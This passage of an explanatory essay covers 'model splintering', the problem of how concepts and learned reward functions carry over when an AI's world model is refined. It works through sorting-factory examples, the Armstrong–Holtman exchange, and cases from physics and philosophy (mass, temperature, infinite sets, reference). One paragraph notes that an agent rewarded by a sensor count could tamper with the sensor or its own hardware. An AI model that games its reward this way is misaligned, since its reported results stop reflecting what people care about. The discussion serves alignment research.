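For carbon dioxide in one liter, the first term is 24.62 / 0.9573 = 25.7 atm, and subtracting 3.6 for the attraction gives 22.1 atm. Armstrong mentions only the volume of the molecules as a new feature, but the refined model must also include the attraction. Volume alone would give 25.6 atm for nitrogen and 25.7 atm for carbon dioxide, which are almost equal and both further from the ideal value than nitrogen's true figure.

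The top row of the table covers the old model's range, where the ideal law is accurate to within half a percent. The bottom row covers the new environments, where its prediction is about 11% too high for carbon dioxide. By Armstrong's definition, dividing "one liter of gas" into one liter of nitrogen, one liter of oxygen and so on is only a refinement. Pressure is still the force that a gas exerts on each unit of area, and a gauge still measures it. A reward function that subtracts one point for every atmosphere also keeps its meaning, giving −24.2 for the nitrogen and −22.1 for the carbon dioxide. An early summary of Armstrong's idea, written for a newsletter on AI alignment, uses the same example of a liter of gas but describes any such one-to-many division as splintering.

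This verdict depends on the simplicity condition. Suppose a system learned the reward function from examples in the old range, where the measured pressure p and the calculated quantity ngT/V agree closely. A rule using p and a rule using ngT/V would then both count as refactorings within a small tolerance, but for the compressed carbon dioxide they give −22.1 and −24.6. The first rule looks simpler because it uses one feature and the second uses three. But the second might be easier to state for a system with a thermometer and no pressure gauge.

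The equation for a refactoring uses only the values of R on the old environments. As Armstrong notes, two reward functions that agree on all of those environments have the same refactorings, whatever features people used to write them. Suppose the factory manager wrote "count the *red* objects", meant exactly that, and every later model kept the feature "red". A furred cube would not make the order ambiguous, but the reward function would still splinter under the definition, because "smooth" gave the same counts on the original belt. The definition therefore suits goals learned from examples better than goals stated in terms of a feature that survives the refinement.

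### Two routes to the same model

Exact refactorings compose. If M** refines M* through a map q′, and R** is a refactoring of R*, then R**(x) = R*(q′(x)) = R(q(q′(x))) wherever both maps apply, so R** is also a refactoring of R. Natural refactorings need not compose. Armstrong shows this using models with two sets of features, color alone and color with shape, and two sets of environments. In the training environments, every red object is a cube and every blue object is an egg. In the wider world, color and shape are independent.

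Suppose the training belt carries 50 red cubes and 50 blue eggs, and a later belt carries 30 red cubes, 20 red eggs, 30 blue cubes and 20 blue eggs. The original reward function counts red objects, using a model that records only color.

One route first applies the color-only model to the later belt. The model still describes 50 red objects and 50 blue ones, so nothing appears to have changed and "count the red objects" carries over. The second step adds shape. Because the color-only model already covers every object on the later belt, including the red eggs, the map translates all of them and the reward function has one refactoring, which gives 50.

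The other route goes straight from the training belt to the final model. When both features are included, the training objects are red cubes and blue eggs. "Count the red objects" and "count the cubes" fit these objects equally well and are equally short, but on the later belt the first gives 50 and the second gives 60. The direct step therefore splinters the reward function, although neither step on the first route did.

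The routes differ over which objects count as old cases. The first treats a red egg as an old case because, before anyone recorded its shape, it was just a red object. The second treats it as new because no red egg appeared in training. If the supervisor meant "red", the first route gives the right answer. But the system had no evidence favoring "red" over "cube", and the first route obscures this by extending the reward function before shape is available as a feature.

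Armstrong concludes that a system should look for splintering by comparing its current model directly with a model of the training environment, rather than relying on the chain of earlier refactorings. This requires a good record of that environment. If the system stored only the colors of the training objects, it could not discover later that all the red ones had been cubes.

### What counts as simple, and how close is close enough

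As "grue" and "bleen" showed, a rule's simplicity depends on the features available for stating it. Armstrong points out that this matters even for whether a model records temperature directly or as a difference from a standard value. Suppose all the training took place at 293 kelvin, and the old model did not record temperature. If the refined model adds the temperature, T, then R + T − 293 agrees with R on every old case, but the odd constant makes it look contrived. If the model instead adds D, the difference from 293 kelvin, the same rule becomes R + D, which is short enough to look like a serious alternative to R.

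Armstrong suggests that "simple" might mean algorithmically simple, meaning that the simplest rule has the shortest computer program. A rule's shortest program can vary in length between languages, but the difference has a fixed limit for any two general-purpose languages, because a program in one can include a translator for the other. The choice of language therefore matters little when the rules are very long, but rules such as "red" and "smooth" are so short that the length of the translator could easily change which one counts as simpler.

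Other work on machine learning also relies on simplicity to rule out absurd alternatives. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Koen Holtman, 2021) considers an agent that has to learn how its surroundings will respond to each possible action. One candidate predictor ignores the action and looks up the current situation in a giant table of past observations. It can predict the agent's past experience perfectly, but it is useless for choosing between actions. Holtman would exclude it by requiring good predictions for every combination of situation and action, including combinations that never occurred. A learning system cannot check the ones that never occurred, so in practice it prefers more compact rules. Holtman expects this to work if the agent has enough experience, and especially if some of its actions were random. Random actions help because they separate things that had always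 occurred together, as a furred cube does for the factory's machine.

The approximate version of the definition also needs a threshold. A single furred rube among a billion ordinary ones hardly affects a count, but one mislabeled object could matter a lot if it were a bomb. Whether an error is acceptable therefore depends on the stakes as well as the size of the discrepancy. A fixed threshold can also make it unclear how many successors a concept has. Suppose counts are approximately equal if they differ by no more than 10, and three rules give 1,000, 1,008 and 1,016. The first and second agree, as do the second and third, but the first and third do not. Small errors can also add up over a series of refinements that each look harmless. Armstrong would prefer to replace the yes-or-no test with a degree of splintering. This removes the need for a sharp boundary, but someone still has to decide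 how much splintering should make a system stop or ask for help.

A contrived rule is sometimes correct. One reader asked Armstrong to imagine that the factory manager keeps one rube and one blegg in a display case for visitors. A sorting machine should leave both there, but "sort every rube except that one" looks like the arbitrary exceptions that the simplicity condition is meant to exclude.

The exception exists because the manager wants to show the object to visitors. If the machine's model includes the feature "in the display case", the rule becomes "sort every rube that is not in the display case", which is short and would apply equally well to next month's exhibit. Without that feature, the machine can state the exception only by listing a particular object. The reader similarly concluded that automatically preferring natural extensions is risky when the system does not record enough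 about the world. The displayed rube is still a rube, and a machine that only counts rubes should include it, so the exception is part of the sorting goal, not the definition of a rube.

### When the data change and the model does not

Armstrong presented splintering as a way to analyze what happens when a system encounters data unlike its training data. Holtman thought the connection was weak. His example was a classifier for cats and dogs, similar to the one for wolves and foxes, that takes color pictures of 100 by 100 pixels. It trains only on black cats and white dogs, so it learns to tell them apart by color. White cats and black dogs are outside its training distribution, but it still uses the same F and Q to classify them. On this view, the new pictures cause a distribution shift but no splintering, because splintering happens when a learning system updates its own model.

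He added that most machine-learning systems never change their features in the relevant sense. Deep neural networks usually have a fixed design, and learning changes only the parameters that represent Q. A system that built new causal diagrams as it learned would be a better example of a change in F. But he conceded that the distinction between changing F and changing Q depends on how we describe the system, because we can always choose a large enough F at the start and attribute every later change to Q.

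Armstrong asked why the distinction mattered, since ideas for dealing with one problem might well apply to the other. Holtman answered that it matters for prevention. Designers can guard against a shift in the data by controlling the system's surroundings or helping it detect unfamiliar inputs, and against harmful changes in the model by altering the learning system itself. He agreed that once either problem has occurred, the remedies may be much the same, such as switching off the agent. Armstrong was more interested in what a system could do for itself while it kept running.

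The formal definition supports Armstrong, because his list of refinements includes adding environments while keeping the features. If E contained only black cats and white dogs, a white cat extends E, and "cat" can splinter into a rule about color and a rule about anatomy. But it is hard to decide what E was. A picture of this size has 10,000 pixels with 24 bits each, so the classifier can accept any of 2²⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ pictures. If E already includes all of them, the white cat adds nothing to it. The smaller E exists only in an observer's description, unless the designers build a record of the training data into the system. The definition therefore covers Holtman's example, but he is right that the classifier has not changed in any way that could let it detect the problem.

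The example also exposes a weakness in the definition that neither of them raised in this exchange. "Mostly dark" is easy to state in terms of individual pixels, while "has the anatomy of a cat" is extremely hard. If simplicity is relative to the classifier's own features, the color rule may be the only natural refactoring. Under the definition, "cat" would then not have splintered, even though its new meaning is not the one people wanted.

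Different rules can fit the same data. One machine learning term for this is *predictive multiplicity*, in which competing models fit a problem about equally well but make conflicting predictions. Splintering differs because it requires an earlier model and a concept that has to be carried over from it. When there is no earlier model, as with a classifier trained once and never updated, the two ideas are hard to tell apart.

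Holtman's own proposal was to prevent splintering by limiting the reward function to features that every later model will keep, which should be sensor readings or commands to the machine's moving parts. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* gives the example of an agent whose reward is the signal from a sensor that counts paperclips. However much the agent's model changes, "the number in this input register" can keep its meaning. But the agent then has a reason to raise the number by any available method, including tampering with the sensor or its own hardware. So even though the reward function has not splintered, the number can stop reflecting the paperclips that people cared about.

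### Generalised models as a category

Armstrong developed the mathematics further in a short sequence of posts about *generalised models*, his later name for the triples. He treats them as a *category*, which is a collection of objects connected by arrows called *morphisms*, where an arrow from A to B and an arrow from B to C combine into an arrow from A to C. A refinement goes from a worse model to a better one, but morphisms can also connect two models when neither refines the other.

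The factory's two inspectors show why this is needed. Neither inspector's model refines the other's, but on the original belt "red and smooth" always corresponds to "cube and dark". A combined model with all four features contains both, and each inspector can recover their own model by dropping two features. Two posts in Armstrong's sequence are about this sort of *underlying model*.

Real models seldom match exactly. Suppose the day inspector expects 60% of objects to be red and the night inspector expects 50% to be cubes. No combined model can satisfy both expectations and make every red object a cube, because at least 10% of the objects would have to be red but not cubes. The sequence then discusses *imperfect morphisms*, which relate models that do not match exactly, and connects them with entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty.

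Exact refactorings suit this framework well because composing two of them gives another. The two routes from the training belt show that natural refactorings do not compose this way. An arrow between two models does not indicate whether a reward function is simple to state in either of them, so a category of models would need a separate measure of simplicity to distinguish a concept that splinters from one that carries over.

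## Mass, temperature and size: examples from physics and mathematics

Physics has an exact formula for every successor to Newton's concept of mass, so anyone can calculate how far they diverge. The physicist Lev Okun lists six properties of mass in Newton's mechanics in *The Concept of Mass in the Einstein Year*. Mass measures the amount of matter in a body and the body's inertia, or resistance to changes in motion. It is also the source of the body's gravitational pull. A composite body's mass is the sum of its parts' masses, an isolated body's mass never changes, and observers moving at different speeds all find the same value.

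The six properties always went together, so it hardly mattered which of them defined "mass". Newton defined it as the amount of matter, and his equations worked even though scholars still argue about whether that definition is consistent.

### Several masses in place of one

In special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory of space, time and motion, nothing can travel faster than light, whose speed c is about 300 million meters per second. A moving body has more momentum than Newton's formula (mass times velocity v) predicts. The ratio between the two is

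γ = 1 / √(1 − v²/c²),

which is 1 for a body at rest and 1.25 for a body at 0.6c, and grows without limit as the speed approaches c. Several quantities could therefore inherit the name "mass":

- *Rest mass*, m, is the mass that an observer moving along with the body would measure.
- *Relativistic mass*, γm, is the body's momentum divided by its velocity. It also equals the body's energy divided by c².
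- *Longitudinal mass*, γ³m, is force divided by acceleration when the force acts along the direction of motion.
- *Invariant mass*, M, applies to a whole system with total energy E and total momentum p, and comes from the formula M²c⁴ = E² − p²c². For a single particle it equals the rest mass.

Longitudinal mass contains the cube of γ because force is the rate at which the momentum γmv changes. A push from the side changes a body's direction but not its speed, so γ stays the same and the force is γm times the acceleration. A push from behind raises both the speed and γ, so the momentum grows proportionally faster than the speed. The ratio of force to acceleration in this case is m(γ + v·dγ/dv) = m(γ + γ³v²/c²) = γ³m. Hendrik Lorentz introduced separate masses for the two directions in 1899, according to *Formula E = mc2 in the Year of Physics*, but physicists have almost forgotten them.

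Suppose two particles of rest mass m fly apart in opposite directions at 0.6c. Each has energy 1.25mc², so the total energy is 2.5mc². Their momenta cancel, so the invariant mass of the pair is 2.5m, although the rest masses add up to only 2m.

| Quantity | Particles at 0.6c | Particles at 300 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the two rest masses | 2m | 2m |
| Invariant mass of the pair | 2.5m | 2m, plus 0.5 parts in a trillion |
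| Relativistic mass of each particle | 1.25m | m, plus 0.5 parts in a trillion |
| Longitudinal mass of each particle | 1.95m | m, plus 1.5 parts in a trillion |

At 300 meters per second, a little faster than an airliner, v²/c² is about 10⁻¹². The versions of mass therefore differ by only about one part in a trillion, too little for any balance available to Newton's followers to detect.

The invariant mass of a pair also depends on the angle between the particles' paths. If both particles fly at 0.6c, the pair's mass is 2m when they fly side by side and about 2.26m when they fly at right angles to each other. The same effect occurs inside ordinary objects, because heating them makes their atoms move faster in all directions. Okun calculates that heating a flat iron by 200 degrees increases its mass by one part in a trillion, and that melting ice increases its mass by nearly four parts in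 a trillion. When methane burns in a kitchen stove, the products have about one part in ten billion less mass than the ingredients. Okun points out that these differences are too small to measure directly, which is why chemists could treat mass as both additive and conserved. The difference is much larger in nuclear physics, where a deuteron (a proton and a neutron bound together) has about a thousandth less mass than its parts.

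### What each version of mass keeps

Three properties of Newtonian mass are easy to check with numbers: the masses of parts add up to the total, the total does not change over time, and all observers agree on it. In relativity, each of the leading candidates for the mass of a system of free particles keeps only two of these properties.

| Candidate | Additive | Conserved | Same for all observers |
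|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the rest masses | yes | no | yes |
| Invariant mass of the system | no | yes | yes |
| Total relativistic mass | yes | yes | no |

An electron and its antiparticle, the positron, illustrate all three rows. If they meet almost at rest, they can annihilate into two photons (particles of light, which have no rest mass). The sum of the rest masses then falls from two electron masses to zero, but the invariant mass of the system remains two electron masses. The total relativistic mass also stays the same, but its value depends on the observer. It is two electron masses for an observer at rest and two and a half for one passing at 0.6c.

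The remaining properties do not favor a single candidate either. In *Photons, Clocks, Gravity and the Concept of Mass*, Okun denies that mass in the modern sense measures inertia or the amount of matter, and that it is the source of gravity for moving bodies. In general relativity, Einstein's later theory of gravity, that source is a set of quantities that includes energy and momentum densities.

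Mass could also split in another way, though so far it has not. In Newton's equations the same m determines how strongly a body resists a push and how strongly gravity acts on it. Some writers use separate terms, *inertial mass* and *gravitational mass*, and treat their equality as a law of nature. Okun considers the extra terms redundant and misleading. If a precise experiment found that bodies fall slightly differently, he would attribute the difference to a new force and keep a single concept of mass. So even a clear result would leave physicists to decide whether the concept had split or they had discovered a new force.

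### How "mass" came to mean the invariant quantity

For many years relativistic mass was a serious alternative to rest mass. It preserves Newton's rule that momentum is mass times velocity, and the physicist Richard Tolman wrote in 1912 that it was the best choice for the mass of a moving body. In a 1948 letter, Einstein advised against the idea, saying that nobody could define it clearly, and recommended using only rest mass.

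Okun (1989), in *The Concept of Mass*, argued that modern relativity has only one mass, which does not vary with velocity. His later paper explains why this is the better candidate. Energy and momentum combine into a single four-dimensional quantity, much as east-west and north-south distances combine into one displacement, and mass is the part of it that does not depend on the observer. Every electron therefore has the same mass, however fast it moves. Relativistic mass, by contrast, is just energy divided by c², so physicists don't need a separate term for it. *The mass shell of strong-field quantum electrodynamics* (2013) mentions his further objection that treating mass as a varying resistance to force requires different values for different directions.

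Defenders replied that relativistic mass is helpful in teaching. The relativist Wolfgang Rindler said that it gave him a feeling for the size of a particle's momentum, and that he occasionally used longitudinal mass too. Popular books often say that nothing can pass the speed of light because a body becomes heavier, and so harder to speed up, the faster it moves. Gary Oas, in *On the Abuse and Use of Relativistic Mass*, objects that this explanation is not enough on its own. If two observers moved in opposite directions and their speeds simply added, each could see the other exceed the speed of light, however heavy both had become. Relativity's rules for space and time prevent this, and they imply the speed limit without any mention of growing mass.

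Oas also gave 164 students one of three short passages from popular accounts that use relativistic mass. He then asked them about identical twins standing on scales, one on the ground and the other on a fast train. The twin on the ground weighs 200 pounds. Only 28 students correctly answered that both twins would see the scale on the train read 200 pounds. More than a third thought that the passenger would see his own weight change. Oas calls these results preliminary, and they are weak evidence against relativistic mass because he had no comparison group that read an explanation without it.

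Of the 637 books he surveyed, 477 relied on relativistic mass, but he had found many of the miscellaneous titles by searching for that term, so the trends are more informative than the total. Use of the concept was declining in introductory textbooks and growing in popular books, with no clear trend in specialist works on relativity. A later review, *Learning and teaching Einstein's Theory of Special Relativity* (2020), reports that physicists now prefer invariant mass.

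This was mostly a choice of vocabulary. Both camps predict the same motion for every particle and can calculate all the quantities in the tables. The case for the invariant version is strong because it does not depend on the observer and avoids giving energy a second name. But this shows that the convention is useful, and does not by itself establish what Newton's word "mass" referred to.

### When heat and temperature were one concept

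The history of temperature includes an earlier split, from before anyone had precise formulas. In *When Heat and Temperature Were One*, Marianne Wiser and Susan Carey (1983) studied the writings of the Accademia del Cimento, a scientific academy in seventeenth-century Florence whose members called themselves the Experimenters. The Experimenters built thermometers and used them carefully, but described their results using a single quantity, the "degree of heat".

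This quantity had some of the properties of modern heat and some of modern temperature. A greater degree of heat would melt more ice and also feel hotter. However, a hotter object can easily melt less ice than a cooler one. A 250-gram cup of boiling water is much hotter than a bathtub holding 100 kilograms of water at 40°C, but as each cools to the freezing point, the cup can melt only about 0.3 kilograms of ice, while the tub can melt about 50.

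Wiser and Carey looked at what the Experimenters measured as well as the words they used, since people can use one word for two concepts. The Experimenters' thermometers had no fixed points such as the freezing and boiling points of water. They usually recorded how quickly or how far the liquid in the tube moved, and only rarely the level at which it stopped. They thought of hot and cold bodies as sources that act on their surroundings, and had no principle that bodies in contact eventually reach the same temperature. Their account did not require heat and temperature to be separate quantities. Joseph Black distinguished the two in the eighteenth century, when he studied how much heat different substances need for the same rise in temperature.

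The concept of degree of heat, like the five-year-old's concept of heaviness, already had conflicting uses in the situations it was originally applied to, because large lukewarm bodies and small hot ones were common in Florence. But Newtonian mass gave consistent answers until physicists studied much higher speeds.

### Two definitions of temperature

Modern temperature has itself split in a way that closely resembles the formal definition of splintering. Physicists define the temperature T of an isolated system through its *entropy* S, which depends on how many microscopic arrangements the system could be in. One over the temperature is the rate at which entropy rises as the system gains energy:

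1/T = dS/dE.

The *Boltzmann entropy* is k ln W, where k is a constant and W is the number of arrangements with energy very close to E. The *Gibbs entropy* is k ln Ω, where Ω is the number of arrangements with energy E *or less*.

For an ideal gas of N atoms, the Boltzmann definition gives kT = E/(3N/2 − 1) and the Gibbs definition gives kT = E/(3N/2). With only two atoms, these are E/2 and E/3, so the Boltzmann value is 50% larger. With the 6 × 10²³ atoms in a mole of gas, the two values agree to about one part in 10²⁴, a difference too small for a thermometer to detect.

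The definitions disagree about systems that have a maximum energy. Some atomic nuclei behave like tiny magnets, called *spins*, and in a magnetic field each spin has either a low energy or a high one. Ten spins have only one arrangement in which all are low, 252 in which half are high, and one in which all are high. Beyond the halfway point, adding energy therefore reduces the number of arrangements that have exactly that total energy, so the Boltzmann entropy falls and the Boltzmann temperature becomes negative. The Gibbs count also includes the arrangements at all lower energies, so it never falls, and the Gibbs temperature stays positive.

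The table compares systems of 10 and 20 spins by the change in entropy between neighboring energies. About a quarter of the spins are high in the top two rows, and about three quarters are high in the bottom two.

| System | High spins go from | Boltzmann kT | Gibbs kT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 spins | 2 to 3 | 1.02ε | 0.87ε |
| 20 spins | 4 to 6 | 0.96ε | 0.88ε |
| 10 spins | 7 to 8 | −1.02ε | 22ε |
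| 20 spins | 14 to 16 | −0.96ε | 102ε |

As the number of spins grows, the Boltzmann and Gibbs temperatures both approach 0.91ε if a quarter of the spins are in the high-energy state. If three quarters are, the Boltzmann temperature approaches −0.91ε, while the Gibbs temperature grows without limit.

Edward Purcell and Robert Pound produced such an inverted state in 1951, in the nuclear spins of a lithium fluoride crystal, and physicists came to describe its temperature as negative. The name can mislead, because a system at negative temperature is hotter than any ordinary body, in the sense that it gives up energy to one on contact. In 2013 a group led by Ulrich Schneider and Immanuel Bloch reported a negative temperature for the motion of very cold atoms, which renewed interest in the definition of temperature.

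In *Consistent thermostatistics forbids negative absolute temperatures* (2014), Jörn Dunkel and Stefan Hilbert argued that the usual description was a mistake. They held that an entropy formula should give the right mechanical forces. For example, the pressure calculated from a gas's entropy should equal the average push of its atoms on the walls. The Gibbs entropy meets this requirement exactly, even for a handful of particles, while the Boltzmann entropy meets it only approximately. Dunkel and Hilbert concluded that the Gibbs definition is correct and that no absolute temperature is negative.

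Daan Frenkel and Patrick Warren (2015) replied in *Gibbs, Boltzmann, and negative temperatures* that the Gibbs definition loses a more important property, that bodies have the same temperature once they stop exchanging heat. For example, if the table's inverted sets of 10 and 20 spins are in contact, they settle on average with the same fraction of high spins. Their Boltzmann temperatures are close, and get closer for larger systems, but one Gibbs temperature is almost five times the other. Hilbert, Peter Hänggi and Dunkel argued in *Thermodynamic laws in isolated systems* (2014) that only the Gibbs entropy satisfies exact versions of three basic laws of thermodynamics for a broad class of systems.

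Later work has mostly favored negative temperatures. Pierfrancesco Buonsante, Roberto Franzosi and Augusto Smerzi argued in 2016 that the Boltzmann entropy is consistent after all. A 2021 review by Marco Baldovin and colleagues, *Statistical mechanics of systems with negative temperature*, defended negative temperatures both in and out of equilibrium. Allowing them seems the better choice for large systems, because the main practical use of temperature is to predict which way heat will flow. The advantage is less clear for very small isolated systems, where the Boltzmann definition gets the mechanical forces wrong. Experiments can't easily settle the dispute, since both sides can agree about how many spins are in the high-energy state and which way the energy moves. They disagree about which property of ordinary temperature the extended concept has to keep.

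### Energy in curved spacetime

In most of physics, energy conservation depends on the uniformity of time, meaning that an experiment gives the same result today as tomorrow. In general relativity, spacetime itself can change, so this uniformity can fail and there may be no conserved total energy. Physicists also cannot assign a definite amount of energy to each point in a gravitational field, as they can in an electric field, because a freely falling observer detects no gravitational field nearby.

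Physicists can still define the total energy of an isolated star by its gravitational effect far away. One definition, the *ADM energy*, includes any gravitational waves that the star has given off. Another, the *Bondi energy*, falls as the waves leave. The definitions agree for a star that gives off no waves.

Neither definition applies to an expanding universe filled with matter, because it has no empty region far from everything. The expansion has stretched the wavelength of the oldest light we can observe by a factor of about 1,100, so each photon has lost more than 99.9% of its energy. There is no generally accepted definition of total energy under which something else gains what the photons lose. Energy therefore has one clear successor in some spacetimes and several in others, but apparently no conserved total can be defined for spacetimes in general.

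### Whether physics usually leaves one successor

In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, the host, Daniel Filan, asked whether physicists could have carried concepts such as energy and inertial mass into relativity in many different ways. Armstrong answered "not really". He thought extrapolations in physics tend to be clear and unique, unlike the old idea of hot and cold, which led directly to two later concepts, the physical quantity and the way warmth feels. But he added that physics may look this way only because physicists discarded the alternatives. Later in the interview he named energy in general relativity as a possible exception.

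The history of mass supports the caveat more than the original answer. Relativistic mass was simple, worked for every old case, and was still common in print a century after Einstein's theory. It looks like an obvious mistake only to people who learned the modern vocabulary first.

Armstrong's explanation is that the world turned out to have simple underlying laws, and that older concepts approximate quantities in those laws. This explains why a good successor to an older concept usually exists, but not why there should be only one, since an approximate concept can be the limit of several exact ones. As speeds fall, m, γm and γ³m all approach Newtonian mass, and as a gas gets larger, its Boltzmann and Gibbs temperatures both approach its ordinary temperature.

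Physics has also abandoned some concepts without replacing them. Armstrong's slides list the elements and celestial spheres of Aristotle's physics under "physical model splintering". In the interview he said that the Greek concepts of air and fire have no real counterpart today, although the prediction that a rock will fall into a pond still holds. Filan objected that people still talk about air and fire and mostly agree about which is which. Both seem right, since people kept using the everyday categories after physics dropped the theory of natural upward and downward motion.

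Felt warmth is a different kind of case because no new theory of heat was needed to show that it can disagree with temperature. A steel spoon and a wooden spoon from the same drawer are at the same temperature, but the steel feels colder because it carries heat away from the hand faster. Temperature, the physical concept that developed from felt warmth, then split again into the Boltzmann and Gibbs versions, so physical concepts can splinter too.

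Other quantities do support Armstrong. Electric charge remains additive, conserved and the same for all observers in special relativity, whereas no version of mass has all three properties. Mass, temperature and energy are well known as examples because they caused trouble, and a few such examples cannot establish how often concepts in physics split. "Usually" may well be true of physical quantities as a whole.

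### The sizes of infinite collections

Mathematical concepts have exact definitions, and Franklin and colleagues claim that mathematically formalized concepts do not splinter. "Same size" is a good test of this claim.

We can compare the sizes of collections using two familiar principles. The first is that two collections are the same size if their members can be paired one to one with none left over. A host can use pairing to check that there are as many plates as guests without counting either. The second is that the whole is larger than its part. For finite collections these principles never conflict, because if you take away even one plate, you can no longer pair the remaining plates with the original set.

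The two principles conflict for the whole numbers 1, 2, 3, … and the even numbers 2, 4, 6, …. Pairing each number n with 2n uses every whole number and every even number exactly once, so by the pairing principle the two collections are the same size. But the even numbers leave out 1, 3, 5 and so on, so by the principle that a part is smaller than the whole, there are fewer of them.

Galileo discussed the same puzzle in 1638, using square numbers, and concluded that "equal", "greater" and "less" do not apply to infinite quantities. In splintering terms, he thought the concept of size had no successor for infinite collections. In the 1870s Georg Cantor began to develop a theory of infinite size based on pairing, in which some infinite collections are larger than others. He proved that no pairing can match the whole numbers with all the points on a line, so there are more points than whole numbers.

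Vieri Benci and Mauro Di Nasso (2003) later showed, in *Numerosities of labelled sets*, that the part-whole principle can also support a consistent theory. In their system a collection is always larger than any of its proper parts, so there are fewer even numbers than whole numbers. But the principle cannot compare the even numbers with the odd numbers, since neither collection contains the other, so a complete theory needs further rules, some of them arbitrary. For example, finite counting doesn't determine whether the infinite number of whole numbers is even or odd. Another drawback is that adding 1 to every whole number has to produce a smaller collection, because 2, 3, 4, … leaves out 1.

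If "natural" means simple and free of arbitrary choices, Cantor's version is arguably the only natural successor. On that view, "same size" did not strictly splinter, although it lost a property that had once seemed essential. There are at least two successors if keeping the part-whole principle matters more than avoiding arbitrary choices. The formal definition does not settle which view is right, because it leaves the standard of simplicity open.

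The primer's claim is true in a limited sense. Once someone has defined "same size" as pairing, the definition settles how the even numbers compare with the whole numbers, and no later discovery will make the answer ambiguous. But this is because the definition stays fixed, and people can do much the same outside mathematics. For example, "the heart has stopped" applied just as clearly to the transplant patient as to the corpse, and the difficulty was deciding whether "dead" should still mean that.

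Formalizing a concept does not remove this choice, because several exact definitions can agree on every case in the old model. In Newton's mechanics, for example, momentum divided by velocity and force divided by acceleration always give the same mass.

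## Whether the old concept already settled the new cases

When a concept splits, people have to choose which version to keep using. In choosing, they may be discovering what the concept meant all along, finding that it meant nothing definite for the new cases, or deciding what it will mean from now on. If the factory manager calls the furred red cube a rube, that fits all three accounts, but they differ over whether the manager could have been wrong. Calling the cube a blegg would have been a mistake if the old concept already settled the case, and otherwise just another acceptable way to extend the word.

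People often decide how a word applies to a new case because its existing meaning doesn't settle the matter. But they can also decide against a settled meaning. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union adopted a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto, which astronomers had counted as a planet for 76 years. Because the new definition reclassified an old case, it replaced the old concept and was not a successor to it.

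### Words for things with a hidden nature

The best case for discovery comes from the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. In their view, people can attach a word such as "gold" to some samples, and the word then applies to anything of the same kind, even if nobody yet knows what defines that kind. Gold turned out to be the element whose atoms have 79 protons. Kripke suggested that even if gold turned out to be blue and its yellow color an optical illusion, it would still be gold.

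Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and Reference*, imagined a planet called Twin Earth, where the lakes contain a liquid that seems just like water but has a long chemical formula, abbreviated XYZ. Visitors from Earth would call it water at first, then correct themselves after analyzing it. Putnam thought that the word "water" on Earth already excluded XYZ in 1750, when no chemist could have told the liquids apart. This view explains how people can be wrong about a substance that passes every test they have. It might also imply that a furred red cube in the factory was a rube all along if it contained palladium.

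Jade is a harder test. In 1863 the French mineralogist Alexis Damour showed that people were using the name for two minerals, nephrite (a silicate of calcium, magnesium and iron) and jadeite (a silicate of sodium and aluminum). "Jade" might have meant only nephrite, because Chinese carvers had worked nephrite for thousands of years before jadeite arrived in quantity from Burma in the eighteenth century. Or it might have named no kind at all, because the samples had no single nature. In practice people kept the word for both minerals. Putnam accepted this, and added that if XYZ had been as plentiful on Earth as H₂O, there would have been two kinds of water. So when the samples have different natures, what the word covers depends on later usage as well as on the samples.

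Kuhn, in *Dubbing and Redubbing*, found a similar problem with water. Ice and steam are also H₂O, but chemists in 1750 classified substances largely by whether they were solid, liquid or gas, and they thought water was essentially liquid. Picking out what they called water therefore takes two properties, being H₂O and being liquid, and it is hard to say why two should be enough. Heavy water, whose hydrogen atoms have an extra neutron, freezes at almost 4°C and can kill an animal that drinks nothing else. Kuhn asked whether it is really water, and nothing about how people used the word in 1750 seems to settle the question.

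The general difficulty is that any sample belongs to many kinds at once. Norton (2017) notes in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces* that someone who points at a furry animal and says "cat" might be naming cats, furry things or all living things. The speaker needs a description to narrow this down, and the description may itself fit several kinds. Discovery is a good account of cases like gold, where Kuhn accepted that the theory comes very close to working, because gold is easy to recognize and its samples have stayed much the same throughout its history.

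### Newton's "mass" as a name for two quantities

Hartry Field argued for indefiniteness in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), using the two relativistic quantities that can inherit the name "mass". Ryan (2002), in *Feyerabend and incommensurability*, reconstructs the argument, which has four premises:

1. Newton believed that momentum is mass times velocity, and also that a body's mass is the same in every frame, meaning for observers moving at any speed.
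2. If relativity is correct, no quantity fits both beliefs. Relativistic mass fits the belief about momentum, and rest mass fits the belief about frames.
3. Nothing that Newton said or did gives us a reason to choose one of these quantities over the other as what he was referring to.
4. He was not referring to nothing, because many of his statements about mass were true.

Field concluded that Newton's word *partially denoted* each quantity and fully denoted neither. On his account, there was no fact about which quantity Newton meant on any given occasion, whereas an ambiguous word such as "bank" has a definite meaning each time someone uses it.

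A statement can still be definitely true if it is true on both readings:

| Statement | Read as rest mass | Read as relativistic mass | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object on this pan balance has a mass between 1.21 and 1.22 kilograms | true | true | true |
| A body with more mass takes more force to accelerate | true | true | true |
| Momentum is mass times velocity | false | true | indefinite |
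| Mass is the same in every frame | true | false | indefinite |
| Both of the last two statements | false | false | false |

One odd result is that "exactly one of Newton's two beliefs was true" is definitely true, although there is no fact about which one.

Field returned to the subject in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, with the example of "heavier than" before Newton. People used the phrase almost entirely for things on the Earth's surface, where an object with more mass also weighs more. But a 10-kilogram rock on the Moon weighs less than a 5-kilogram rock on the Earth, about 16 newtons compared with 49. In Field's view, there was no fact about which of these rocks was heavier in the old sense. Newton distinguished mass from weight, Einstein's theory then revealed a further distinction within mass, and Field expects that future physicists may find distinctions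 within our own terms.

The philosopher David Papineau objected that if "rest mass" may itself be indefinite, we can't use it to show that Newton's statements were definitely true. Ryan agrees. The objection seems stronger against general laws than against the reading on the pan balance, because any future quantity worth calling "mass" would have to give nearly the same result for an ordinary weighing.

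### One referent, or a different one on each occasion

John Earman and Arthur Fine rejected Field's third premise in *Against Indeterminacy* (1977). According to Ryan, they argued that Newton was referring to rest mass, and that modern physicists use "mass" only for that quantity. They accepted that partial reference was possible in principle.

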